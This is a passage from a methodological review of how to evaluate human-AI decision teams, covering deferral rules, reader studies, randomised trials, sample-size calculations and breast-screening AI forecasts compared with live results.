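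Showing people the AI's output mattered much less once the AI decided the cases it was confident about. The last two designs in the table differ by only 0.2 points, which could easily be due to chance. On the statements left to people, the AI's probability is close to the middle of the scale, so seeing it helps them little. The advice in the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues was more useful on uncertain cases because it included quotations that people could judge for themselves.

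#### Using the curve for a newer model

Estimating a response curve requires decisions from people who saw the AI's probabilities, along with the correct answers. Agarwal and colleagues argue that an evaluator can reuse the curve when the AI improves. They replaced GPT-4o's probabilities with those of GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, and kept the old curve. The best design still passed some statements to people, but its estimated accuracy was barely higher than if GPT-5.6 Sol had decided everything.

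They did not test this forecast on people, and it depends on a stronger assumption than the earlier ones. The curve records how people did on statements about which GPT-4o was uncertain. Statements about which a much better model is still uncertain may be harder for people too, which would shrink even the small benefit of asking them. People may also come to trust a better model more. The changes that Jain and colleagues saw in practised fact-checkers are another reason to remeasure the curve from time to time.

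### Simulated users

This kind of curve suits an AI that displays a number, but it is harder to apply to a chatbot, where people can type anything. Chang and colleagues therefore trained a language model to imitate their users. The simulated user receives a question, writes messages to the chatbot, and then picks an answer. The researchers trained it on real conversations about 237 of their questions and compared its accuracy with real people's on each of the other 159.

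| Method of predicting users' accuracy | Correlation, GPT-4o | Correlation, Llama |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone, answering freely | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Simulated user before training | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Simulated user after training | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Before training, the simulated user predicted people's accuracy less well than the AI's own accuracy did. It rarely made the mistakes that people make, so it greatly overestimated how well they would do. Training on real conversations corrected much of this overestimate, but for Llama the improvement over testing the AI alone was small. The trained simulator's accuracy on a question still differed from real users' accuracy by 15 to 17 points on average. Some of that difference is noise, because each question had only about seven real answers per chatbot.

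The Oxford medical trial also tested simulated patients in place of its participants, but they did not predict the real participants' failures. An untrained simulator needs no human data, but these two checks suggest that its results will usually be too optimistic. The trained version first needs thousands of real conversations. It can then save effort on new questions of the same kind, but Chang and colleagues tested it only with the two chatbots in its training data, so there is no evidence yet that it can predict how people would do with a new chatbot.

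## Reader studies, live trials and other prospective designs

A prospective study collects new decisions, so the evaluator can choose the conditions under which people make them. The designs differ in cost and in which human decisions they record: h(none), made without AI; h(abstain), made when the AI withholds its output; or h(shown), made when people can see that output.

| Design | Human decisions it reveals | Main omission |
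|---|---|---|
| Silent running | h(none) on current cases | Any response to the AI |
| People judge only deferred cases, with the real message | h(abstain), or h(shown) if advice comes with the case | Solo decisions on the same cases |
| Reader study with no-AI, silent and announced arms | h(none) and both kinds of h(abstain) | Real consequences and months of use |
| Trial randomised by case | h(shown) or h(abstain), beside an imperfect h(none) | Effects that carry over between cases |
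| Trial randomised by clinician | h(none) in one group, the team's decisions in the other | Changes to how a whole department works |
| Trial randomised by site | The same, under full working conditions | Precision, unless many sites take part |

### Running the AI silently

In silent running, a hospital records the AI's output on every new case but shows it to nobody, and physicians work as usual. This produces the AI's answer and h(none) for each case, which are the data needed for a replay. Any estimate for a team therefore still depends on the unchanged-behaviour assumption.

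Silent running avoids several weaknesses of old records. The X-rays come from the hospital's current patients and scanners, and the physicians are treating real people. The evaluator can also set the deferral rule in advance, so a lucky choice of threshold can't inflate the result. A few weeks of silent running would show what share of cases the rule defers in practice, which matters because Wundram and Baumgartner found that a small change in threshold could make that share jump.

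Patients whom the AI flags but physicians send home still have no test result. A hospital that plans ahead can offer a follow-up test to a random sample of them, which is rarely possible with an old archive.

### Testing people on the deferred cases

If the AI decides the kept cases alone, the only human term in the replay formula is people's accuracy on the deferred cases. An evaluator can measure this by giving people those cases with the message they would see in practice, and use the result in place of their solo accuracy. For the Michigan ARDS study, each physician would need to read about 86 X-rays instead of 414. If the evaluator doesn't add other cases, people also see the same mix of cases as in real use.

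Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP*, made a calculation of this kind for legal work. Their AI judged whether claims about a non-disclosure agreement matched its text, and got 237 of 2,091 test claims wrong (11.3%). People with legal or administrative training then made 73 judgments on claims the AI had got wrong, after a warning that it had probably mislabelled them. They scored 34.2% on F1, a measure that combines how many cases of each type people find with how often they are right when they name that type. The researchers put this into the formula:

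0.887 × 100% + 0.113 × 34.2% = 92.6%.

The 100% comes from assuming a perfect deferral rule, which sends people every claim the AI gets wrong and no others. People would need about 14 hours for the deferred claims, compared with 123 hours for all the claims.

The researchers' best deferral model caught only 30% of the AI's errors. Even if it never deferred a correct answer, the gain over the AI alone would be about 1.2 points instead of 3.9. The formula also works only with accuracy, not F1, because the F1 scores of two groups of cases don't average to the F1 score of the whole. Participants saw explanations of the AI's answers, so their decisions were h(shown), not h(abstain).

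The labels are a bigger problem. One researcher re-examined 29 of the judgments and changed 11 of the labels, which raised the participants' score on those 29 from 34.9% to 79.4%. The researcher changed a label only after agreeing with the participant's reasoning, so the corrections could only help the participants. Their real performance probably lies between the two figures, which is a very wide range for the one number the study was designed to measure.

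This design can estimate how well a team will do, but it doesn't show why. If people get 60% of deferred cases right, the evaluator can't tell whether the message lowered their accuracy or the cases were hard.

### Reader studies with three arms

To test the unchanged-behaviour assumption, a reader study should give people the same deferred cases under three conditions: no AI, silent abstention and announced abstention. The difference between announced abstention and no AI is the error in the replay's human term. Comparing silent abstention with no AI isolates the effect of knowing that an AI is involved, and comparing announced with silent abstention isolates the effect of the announcement.

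None of the three abstention experiments described earlier had all of these conditions. Bondi et al. left out the no-AI condition, and Jabbour et al. and Hemmer et al. left out silent abstention.

Testing one person under all three conditions in a single session is hard, because someone who has read about an AI can't go back to not knowing about it. This is presumably why Jabbour and colleagues put the no-AI cases first, despite the drawbacks of a fixed order. They then introduced the AI using photographs of everyday objects, to avoid biasing clinicians' view of its medical ability.

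Separate groups avoid the problem but need more people, since nobody serves as their own comparison. One compromise would be to start everyone with a few cases without AI, then randomly assign each person to one of three conditions: no AI, AI with silent abstention, or AI with announced abstention. The opening cases would measure each person's skill, and the group that continued without AI would show how much people change during a session even without it.

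A reader study still can't reproduce real consequences or the habits people form over months, and it often has an unrealistic case mix.

### Randomising cases, clinicians or hospitals

In a randomised live trial, chance decides where people use the system in their real work.

Randomising by case is usually the most precise option, because each physician works under both conditions and differences in skill largely cancel out. But a physician who uses the AI for some patients may read the others differently, so the cases without AI give only an approximation of h(none). The worklist is also unrealistic, because the no-AI cases include many easy X-rays that a deferral system would remove. A hospital that already uses deferral could instead compare announced with silent abstention under real conditions by attaching a notice to a random half of the deferred cases.

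Randomising by clinician gives one group the system for all of their work and gives the control group no access to it. The control group's decisions are much closer to h(none), the group with the system gets the real worklist, and a long trial can detect changes in skill. However, colleagues discuss cases, and a difference between two groups of 10 physicians may just reflect who was in each group.

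Randomising by site measures the combined effect of everything that changes when a hospital adopts the system, such as staffing, scheduling and arbitration. Hospitals also differ in their patients and equipment, so a trial with two or three hospitals in each group would provide little evidence about the AI.

Whatever the unit, the control arm should run the deferral rule silently. Otherwise, the evaluator won't know which control cases the system would have deferred, and can't compare people's accuracy on the same kind of case across arms.

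### How many decisions a trial needs

Suppose people are right on 60% of deferred cases under one condition, and researchers want to detect a rise to 65% under another. They want an 80% chance of finding a difference this large (80% power), with a 5% significance level. The usual formula gives

decisions per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.65 × 0.35) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,470.

If the rule defers 20% of cases, each arm needs about 7,350 cases to produce 1,470 deferred ones. The clinicians in the study by Jabbour and colleagues made only about 490 diagnoses for which the AI had hidden its prediction, so the lack of a significant drop in their accuracy is weak evidence that there was none.

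The formula treats every decision as independent, but decisions by the same physician tend to be alike. To allow for this, researchers multiply the number by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of decisions per physician and ρ is the correlation between them. With 50 deferred cases per physician and a correlation of 0.02, the requirement nearly doubles to about 2,900 decisions per arm, from 58 physicians and 14,500 cases. In a trial randomised by hospital, with 500 deferred cases at each and a correlation of 0.01, each arm would need about 8,800 decisions from 18 hospitals.

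The effect of a deferral message is harder to detect from overall accuracy alone. Suppose a trial compares two messages and the AI is right on 90% of the kept cases in both arms. The five-point rise on deferred cases then raises overall accuracy by only one point, from 84% to 85%. Detecting that rise would take about 20,500 cases per arm instead of 7,350, because the kept cases add noise but no information about the message.

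Rare conditions are even harder to study. In the earlier screening example, 2,000 of 10,000 mammograms were deferred, and 56 of those showed cancer. Detecting a rise in sensitivity from 60% to 65% on deferred mammograms requires 1,470 cancers among them in each arm, which means screening about 262,500 women per arm.

### Comparing people, AI and both in one trial

Ben-Michael and colleagues worked out what researchers can learn from a trial that randomizes whether a person sees the AI's recommendation before making the final decision. Every case must have some chance of being in either arm, and the recommendation must affect the outcome only through the decision. In their bail trial, the second condition means that the algorithm's recommendation can change a defendant's behavior only by changing the bail decision.

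Nobody can observe what defendants who had to post cash bail would have done without that requirement, so nobody can count the unnecessary bail decisions in either arm. Random assignment still lets researchers estimate the difference in that count between the two arms.

| | No recommendation | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Released, no trouble | 600 | 610 |
| Released, trouble | 150 | 130 |
| Cash bail | 250 | 260 |

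Let N be the number of defendants in each arm who would cause no trouble if released. N is unknown, but apart from chance it is the same in both arms. The judge imposed bail unnecessarily in N − 600 cases without the recommendation and N − 610 with it. The recommendation therefore prevented 10 unnecessary bail decisions, as well as 20 releases that would have led to trouble. In total, the judge made 30 fewer mistakes per 1,000 cases with the recommendation, even though the total number of mistakes in each arm is unknown.

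The two kinds of mistake may not be equally serious. If an unnecessary bail decision is k times as bad as a release that leads to trouble, then

change in harm = change in share released who cause trouble − k × change in share released who don't.

In Dane County, the recommendations did not significantly change the judge's error rate for missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes.

#### An AI that never decides

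The trial had no arm in which the algorithm decided alone, but the algorithm's recommendation was recorded for every case. The comparison is uncertain only because of the defendants whom the algorithm would have released but the judge did not, who are like the untested patients in the lung cancer example.

Of the 943 cases without a recommendation, 89 (9.4%) involved such defendants. Each could count for or against the algorithm, so the possible difference between its error rate and the judge's spans about 19 percentage points. In the other arm, where the judge saw the recommendation, the judge required bail against a recommended release in only 7.4% of cases, so outcomes are known for more of the people the algorithm would have released. Because cases were assigned to the two arms at random, researchers can apply what they learn from one arm to the other, which narrows the range to about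 15 points or less.

This works for any AI that can run on the recorded cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues tried it with Llama 3, a language model that was not used in the trial, and found that Llama 3 too would have required unnecessary bail more often than the judge did.

#### Rules for showing or following the AI

The researchers also used the trial to look for a better policy on when to show the judge the recommendation. For predicting new crimes, the best rule they found was to show it only for defendants with fairly high risk scores and a warning flag for violence. They estimated that this would lower the judge's error rate by one percentage point compared with never showing it.

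That estimate assumes the judge would react to a missing recommendation as in the trial, where it was missing at random. Under the new rule, the judge could infer from a missing recommendation that the defendant was not in the highest-risk group, and might therefore release more people.

Another rule determined when to follow the algorithm outright. The estimate for this rule combines the algorithm's decisions on some cases with the judge's unaided decisions on the rest, so it is a replay even though the data come from a randomised trial. Randomising the advice gives good evidence about h(shown), but it doesn't by itself show how a judge would decide cases the algorithm had deferred.

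### Choosing which tasks to re-run

A randomised trial needs some people or cases without AI, but many organisations have already given AI tools to everyone. These organisations can see how well people and AI do together, but not how either would have done alone on the same tasks. In *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, Khosravi and Huo argue that an organisation should keep the joint workflow only if it beats both the human alone and the AI alone. Their method, TEAM-DESIGN, selects which tasks to re-run with each alone when there isn't enough money to re-run them all.

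1. Do a small pilot set of tasks in all three ways.
2. Use the pilot to predict how the human or the AI would do alone on other tasks, based on recorded information such as run time or failed tests. Also estimate how inaccurate these predictions are.
3. Give each remaining task one probability of a human re-run and another of an AI re-run. Then draw at random, so that a task may get neither, one or both.
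4. Estimate the team's average gain over each baseline, correcting the predictions with the results of the re-runs.
5. Keep the workflow only if the lower 95% confidence limits of both gains are above the required minimum.

#### The corrected estimate

If q is the probability of a re-run, each task contributes

team result − predicted result − (actual result − predicted result) ÷ q.

The last term applies only if the re-run takes place. Suppose the team succeeded on a coding task (a result of 1), the pilot predicts that a developer alone would succeed 60% of the time, and q is 0.2. Without a re-run, the estimated gain is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. With a re-run, the estimate is 0.4 − 0.4 ÷ 0.2 = −1.6 if the developer succeeds and 0.4 + 0.6 ÷ 0.2 = 3.4 if the developer fails.

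These numbers look strange for a single task but average out correctly. If developers really succeed on 70% of such tasks, the average is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × (0.7 × −1.6 + 0.3 × 3.4) = 0.30, which is the true gain, even though the pilot's prediction was ten points too low. A poor pilot makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it.

#### The square-root rule

The probability of a re-run is

q = √(λ × s ÷ (η × d² × c)).

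- s is the average squared error of the predictions for tasks of this kind.
- c is the cost of the re-run.
- d is how far the team's estimated gain over this baseline is above the required minimum.
- λ divides priority between the two comparisons, and η scales the probabilities to fit the budget.

The rule assigns a higher re-run probability, q, to tasks whose baseline is hard to predict and a lower one to tasks that are expensive to re-run. With everything else equal, q is inversely proportional to the square root of the cost, so a re-run that costs four times as much gets half the probability. The square root comes from balancing the uncertainty that a re-run can remove, which is proportional to 1/q, against the expected cost, which is proportional to q. The method also sets a minimum probability, so every task has some chance of a re-run.

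The distance d matters because smaller gains take more data to confirm. With equally noisy data, confirming a gain of 1 point takes 100 times as many tasks as confirming a gain of 10. The workflow has to pass both comparisons, so extra evidence for the easier one doesn't help. TEAM-DESIGN therefore searches for the value of λ that makes the harder comparison as easy as possible.

#### When it helps

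Khosravi and Huo tested the rule on simulated tasks. The table shows how often each method concluded that the team beat both baselines. Neyman allocation, an older method, accounts for uncertainty and cost but not the size of the gain.

| Simulated situation | TEAM-DESIGN | Neyman allocation | Even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gain much harder to establish | 77.1% | 65.1% | 65.8% |
| The same, with human re-runs five times as expensive | 57.9% | 54.1% | 45.2% |
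| Both gains about equally hard | 39.1% | 44.4% | 43.7% |
| No real gain over the human | 3.6% | 4.6% | 4.8% |

In the last row, concluding that the team beats both is a mistake, and all three methods make it less than 5% of the time, the intended limit. TEAM-DESIGN does worse than the others when both gains are equally hard to establish, because there is no imbalance to exploit and a noisy pilot can make it spend too much of the budget on one comparison. A larger pilot reduces this disadvantage. TEAM-DESIGN's advantage over Neyman allocation also nearly disappears when human re-runs cost ten times as much as AI ones, because the budget then covers too few human re-runs.

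A test based on real chest X-ray readings shows that no rule can do much with too few data. The researchers shifted the average results so that the team's gain over the AI was 0.010 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a fifth of the full budget, the typical error in estimating this gain was clearly lower for TEAM-DESIGN (0.0104) than for Neyman allocation (0.0157), but it was still as large as the gain. Even when every case had a re-run, only 9% of the simulations established that the team beat both baselines.

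#### Six clinical settings and a coding benchmark

The researchers also reanalysed two studies in which clinicians judged the same cases with and without AI. Each judgment was a probability and was scored as 1 minus its squared error. If the patient has the condition, for example, a judgment of 80% scores 0.96. The table shows the average difference in score between clinicians using the AI and each baseline.

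| Setting | Compared with clinician alone | Compared with AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, design 2, no patient history | +0.006 | −0.018 |
| Chest X-ray, design 2, with history | +0.002 | −0.014 |
| Chest X-ray, design 3, no history | +0.019 | −0.025 |
| Chest X-ray, design 3, with history | +0.011 | −0.016 |
| Melanoma, AI prediction | +0.084 | −0.021 |
| Melanoma, AI prediction with explanation | +0.071 | −0.033 |

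Clinicians scored higher with the AI in all six settings, though in two of the X-ray settings the gain could be due to chance. In every setting, they would have scored higher still by leaving the decision to the AI. A study that compared assisted clinicians only with unaided ones would not have shown this. But the six settings come from only two studies, and some clinicians judged the same case more than once. The results are also for h(shown) on every case, so they don't rule out a deferral system that would beat both baselines.

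The coding benchmark gave the opposite result. The AI alone solved 0.67% of the tasks, people alone solved 18.89%, and people with the AI solved 31.11%. Its creators designed the benchmark for collaboration, so the gain is not surprising. It also reports only overall rates, which aren't enough to try out TEAM-DESIGN.

A human re-run isn't quite h(none) either, because the person's unaided skill may have declined after months of working with AI.

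### Practical limits of live trials

Scoring the decisions can take more work than collecting them. The Michigan study used at least six physicians to label each X-ray. Doing the same for 1,470 deferred cases in each of two arms would take at least 17,640 reviews.

Outcomes can also be slow to arrive. The British mammogram records used to test CoDoC included 39 months of follow-up. By the end of a screening trial with equally long follow-up, the AI would be more than three years old. The bail study was still using interim data when it appeared in 2025.

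Software development shows how quickly results can go out of date. In a trial that the research organisation METR ran from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI (METR, 2026). The trial had only 16 developers (Rogelberg, 2026, *Experienced software developers assumed AI would save them a chunk of time*). By early 2026, METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had a year earlier, but its new trial couldn't establish by how much.

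#### When people don't want to work without AI

METR's new trial began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers chose tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. With AI, tasks took an estimated 18% less time for developers who had been in the first trial and 4% less for new recruits. Both confidence intervals included zero.

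METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because some developers refused to take part if they had to do half of their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made both problems worse.

Random assignment can't correct for tasks that people never submit to a trial. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that take 10 hours each without AI. AI halves the time for 40 of them and makes no difference to the rest, so it saves 20% overall. If the developer doesn't submit 30 of the 40 tasks that AI speeds up, the trial will show a saving of only about 7%.

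This had already happened to some extent in the first trial. A participant writes in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that they held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI.

Some developers in the new trial were also less likely to finish tasks once they learned they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of them. The same behaviour would undermine TEAM-DESIGN, whose correction works only if the randomly chosen re-runs take place. If developers skip the human re-runs they expect to struggle with, people working alone will look better than they are.

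METR is considering running shorter, better-paid experiments or giving everyone fixed tasks. It could also assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or none. That would give developers less reason to hold back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join, and the trial would be less able to detect an effect.

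## Breast screening forecasts compared with live results

Unusually, breast screening has both replays and large live studies of similar AI systems. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram independently. If either finds something suspicious, they discuss it, often with a senior colleague, and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a clear screen and the next one due, reveal some of what the readers missed, but counting them takes two years or more.

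In each comparison below, the live system differed from the simulated one, so changed human behaviour is only one possible reason for a gap between forecast and result.

### A German replay and the system that followed

In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (2022), Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues used almost 1.2 million mammograms from eight German screening sites. They developed their AI on data from six of the sites and tested it partly on data from the other two, which supplied 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal mammograms. The AI cleared mammograms with low scores and marked those with high scores as suspicious. For the rest, the replay used the radiologist's recorded decision. The researchers chose the thresholds for low and high scores on a separate set of mammograms.

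At the two new sites, single radiologists had found 87.2% of the cancers and correctly cleared 93.4% of the healthy women. The AI alone did worse on both measures (84.6% and 91.3%). Dividing the work between the AI and radiologists raised the figures to 89.8% and 94.3%, and the AI would have correctly cleared 63.0% of mammograms without a radiologist.

These sensitivities are shares of the cancers that screening had found. Unlike the British records used to test CoDoC, the German data left out interval cancers, so two radiologists together have 100% sensitivity by definition. The replay can therefore forecast whether one reader would do better with the AI, but not whether a screening programme would find more cancers.

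Leibig and colleagues also assumed that radiologists would accept every AI decision. But in the planned product, radiologists make the final decision. A mammogram that the AI classifies as normal arrives with a prefilled normal report. If a radiologist judges a mammogram normal but the AI has classified it as highly suspicious, a warning called the safety net appears.

#### The PRAIM study

Between July 2021 and February 2023, 12 German sites used a later version of this system in ordinary screening. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, compared 260,739 women in an AI group with 201,079 in a control group. A woman was in the AI group if at least one of her two readers reported her mammogram using the AI software. (The study is known as PRAIM. Employees of Vara, the company that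 makes the system, helped write both papers.)

Radiologists chose their software for each mammogram, so the women were not randomly assigned to the AI and control groups. The radiologists' worklists also showed which mammograms the AI had tagged as normal. Some radiologists read those with the AI software, then switched to their usual program for the rest, partly because the AI software at first couldn't enlarge all four images at once. As a result, the control group had a higher proportion of suspicious mammograms. The AI tagged 53.3% of the control group's mammograms as normal, compared with 59.4% of the AI group's.

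The researchers had to abandon their original analysis plan and instead weighted the data to balance the two groups by the AI's prediction and by which radiologists had read the mammogram. After weighting, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, a relative difference of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 in the AI group and 38.3 in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance.

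Without the weighting, the detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 in the AI group and 6.0 in the comparison group, and the recall rates were 44.5 and 38.4 per 1,000. The AI group therefore had the higher recall rate before weighting and the lower one after it. Eisemann and colleagues ran several checks that supported the weighted figures, but these figures still depend on a statistical model as well as on what happened in the clinics.

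| | Replay, two new sites | Live study |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms cleared or tagged as normal by the AI | 63.0% | 56.7% |
| Cancers found | One reader: up from 87.2% to 89.8% of known cancers | Two readers: 6.7 per 1,000 women with AI, 5.7 without |
| False alarms | One reader: specificity up from 93.4% to 94.3% | Two readers: 37.4 recalls per 1,000 women with AI, 38.3 without |
| Mammograms tagged as normal | Readers accept every tag | 5.2% in the AI group went to a consensus discussion |
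| Safety-net warnings | Readers accept every warning | Readers accepted 48% |

The forecasts that depended only on the AI and the images were close to the live results. The developers had set the thresholds on past mammograms so that about 60% would be tagged normal and 1.5% would trigger the safety net. In live use, the figures were 56.7% and 1.5%.

The detection results are harder to compare. In the AI group, radiologists saw a safety-net warning on 2,233 mammograms that they had judged unsuspicious. They accepted 1,077 of the warnings, and 204 of these cases turned out to be cancer. That is 0.8 cancers per 1,000 women in the group, close to the estimated gain of 1.0, though the other reader might have caught some of them anyway. The replay's data left out cancers that both readers would have missed, so missing outcomes are probably the main reason the replay couldn't forecast this gain.

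Radiologists also rejected more than half of the warnings, whereas the replay assumed they would accept every one. It is too early to say whether this was a mistake. If many of the women whose warnings were rejected develop cancer, radiologists rejected too many. Otherwise, they spared these women unnecessary tests. Eisemann and colleagues plan to check after two to three years of follow-up.

#### What radiologists did with mammograms tagged as normal

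The AI software tagged 154,891 mammograms in the AI group as normal. Radiologists still discussed 8,032 of them, recalled 1,905 women and found 20 cancers. These mammograms accounted for 16% of the group's recalls but only about 1% of its detected cancers. Often only one of the two readers had used the AI software, so the other may have raised the concern without seeing the tag.

The AI also scored the control group's mammograms, which allows a rough check on whether the tags made radiologists less careful. Radiologists found 0.13 cancers per 1,000 tagged mammograms in the AI group and 0.23 in the control group. Less careful reading of tagged mammograms would produce this pattern, and radiologists in the AI group did read them faster than untagged ones without a warning (a median of 16 seconds compared with 30). But the comparison includes only 45 cancers, and the mix of radiologists differed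 between the groups. Recall rates for women with tagged mammograms were also similar, at 1.2% in the AI group and 1.1% in the control group, which gives no sign that the tags made radiologists less careful.

Eisemann and colleagues also estimated what would happen if nobody read the tagged mammograms. The AI group's detection rate would still be 16.7% higher than the control group's, its recall rate would be 15.0% lower instead of 2.5% lower, and the number of readings would fall by 56.7%.

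This estimate is also a replay, and it leaves out the effect of changing the worklist. If the tagged mammograms were removed, cancer would be more than twice as common among the mammograms radiologists read.

### Two Stockholm studies of different workflows

In 2020, Dembrower, Wåhlin and colleagues published a simulation of a scheme in which no radiologist would read the mammograms with the lowest AI scores. They used records of 547 women with breast cancer and 6,817 healthy women, weighted to resemble a normal screening population. If the lowest-scoring 60% had gone unread, screening would have missed none of the cancers it originally found. It would have missed 0.3% of them with 70% unread, and 2.6% with 80% unread.

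In the second half of the scheme, women with a normal reading but a very high AI score would get a more sensitive test. Testing the top 5% by AI score would have reached 53 of 200 women who later had an interval cancer, and 121 of 347 whose cancer was found at the next screening. The simulation can't show how many of these cancers the extra test would have found, because the women never had that test. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes a randomised trial that has since started to measure this by offering MRI scans to some women in the top 6.9% of AI scores.

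*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports a live study, ScreenTrustCAD, that tested a different workflow. At a Stockholm hospital, two radiologists and an AI each read the mammograms of 55,581 women without seeing one another's answers. If any of the three found something abnormal, radiologists discussed the case with the AI's output in front of them. The researchers could then calculate how many cancers each combination of readers would have found.

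| | Forecast from past mammograms | Live study |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist and the AI, compared with two radiologists | 2% more cancers found | 4% more (95% confidence interval 0% to 9%) |
| Nobody reads the lowest-scoring 60% | No cancers missed | Not tested |

The researchers had set the AI's threshold at the level that produced the target gain of 2% on 6,625 older mammograms. The live result was close to this target, and chance could explain the difference. One would expect a close match here because the radiologists made their first readings without seeing the AI's output, as in the older records.

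The live study's main contribution was to supply missing outcomes. Of the 269 cancers, 19 were ones that only the AI had flagged.

The result for one radiologist and the AI is still partly a replay, because a second radiologist also read every mammogram. Radiologists might read differently if they knew their only partner was an AI.

The German study provides indirect evidence on leaving mammograms unread. The 56.7% of mammograms that the AI tagged as normal included 45 of the 2,881 cancers found, or 1.6%. This is worse than the 2020 simulation, which had no cancers in that group, but the AI and the population were different. A simulation with a few hundred cancers is also too small to distinguish a true miss rate of zero from one of about 1%.

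### MASAI and interval cancers

The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to standard double reading or to screening with AI support. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist read mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas, so the radiologists made their decisions with its output shown to them.

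*Augmentation or erosion?* reports that among the first 80,033 women, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI support and 5.1 without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. For the full trial, the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* gives rates of 6.4 and 5.0, an increase of 29% (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), with 44.2% less reading. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* notes that about 90% of mammograms went to a single reader. Using one reader instead of two for that share cuts readings by 45%, so the saving in work was easy to predict.

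In January 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. That is 12% fewer, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and narrowly did so. It did not establish that AI support reduces interval cancers, although ecancer's news report, *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), presents the 12% as a reduction. An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, describes the difference as non-significant.

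Researchers had used old mammograms to estimate how many interval cancers an AI might prevent. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) ran an AI on the earlier mammograms of 429 women with interval cancers. Two radiologists then judged whether each cancer had been visible and whether the AI had located it correctly. This kind of study gives an upper limit on the number prevented, because a radiologist might not act on the AI's finding.

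| Evidence | Share of interval cancers |
|---|---|
| Highest AI score at the previous screening, in Norwegian records | 45% |
| Could have been spotted at the previous screening | 20% to 30% |
| Reduction in the live trial | 12%, could be due to chance |

The Norwegian figure is for version 1.7 of the AI, which MASAI also used, but it would be a poor forecast because a high score does not prevent an interval cancer. In MASAI, two radiologists read each mammogram that scored 10, with the AI's marks. About one mammogram in ten scored 10, and the radiologists had to clear most of these, including some that showed no visible sign of a cancer found later. The estimate of 20% to 30% is more realistic, but the trial is too small to show whether it was too high.

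#### More cancers found, but few prevented

With AI support, radiologists found 338 cancers at screening, 76 more than the 262 in the control group. But there were only 11 fewer interval cancers (82 compared with 93). So most of the extra cancers probably would not have appeared within two years. Later screening would have found some of them, and finding them earlier may still help those women. Others might never have caused harm.

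This also affects the trial's estimates of sensitivity, which were 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without. Gommers and colleagues calculated sensitivity as the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that screening found. If radiologists in the control group had found 76 more cancers that would never have caused symptoms, their sensitivity would have risen from 73.8% to 78.4% with no fewer interval cancers. A replay that counts only cancers found at screening can't distinguish these harmless cancers from dangerous ones either.

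### Results from Denmark, Britain and Korea

Researchers in Denmark used mammograms from 2014 and 2015 to simulate a screening scheme. *An artificial intelligence based mammography screening protocol* describes a design in which the AI would clear mammograms with scores below 5 and recall women with very high scores, and two radiologists would read the rest. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* gives the results of a simulation with this design. The Danish programme later introduced AI more cautiously, to assist radiologists.

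In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) used an AI in Aberdeen as an extra check after double reading. They could compare their results with those of an earlier retrospective study at the same site.

| Programme and measure | Past mammograms | Live use | Likely reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark, change in reading workload | −62.6% | −33.5% | Different workflow |
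| Denmark, change in false positives | −25.1% | −32% | Different workflow, possibly changed behaviour |
| Aberdeen, share of mammograms flagged by the AI | 13.0% | 14.6% | New imaging software or chance |
| Aberdeen, cancers found by routine double reading | 8.0 per 1,000 | 9.7 per 1,000 | Different case mix, possibly changed behaviour |

Detection in Denmark rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings after AI was introduced. The simulation had forecast only that sensitivity would be no worse.

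The last row of the table matters for any replay that compares a team with people's past performance. Before seeing any AI output, radiologists in Aberdeen found more cancers than in the earlier study and recalled fewer women (4.5% compared with 5.0%). De Vries and colleagues suggest that cancer may have been more common, partly because the pandemic had delayed screening. Radiologists may also have read more carefully because they knew about the study. A team's improvement over current practice might therefore be smaller than its improvement over past performance.

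The AI flagged 1,345 mammograms from women who had not been recalled after routine reading. After another look, radiologists recalled 55 of these women and found 11 cancers, in addition to the 106 found by routine reading. This part of the study was live, but the researchers only simulated the part that would save work, in which the AI would replace the second reader when it agreed with the first that a woman was healthy. Combining this replacement with the extra review would reduce the number of readings by 31% if one person reviewed each flag, but by only 19% if three did. De Vries and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation assumes a change in workload wouldn't affect how well people read mammograms.

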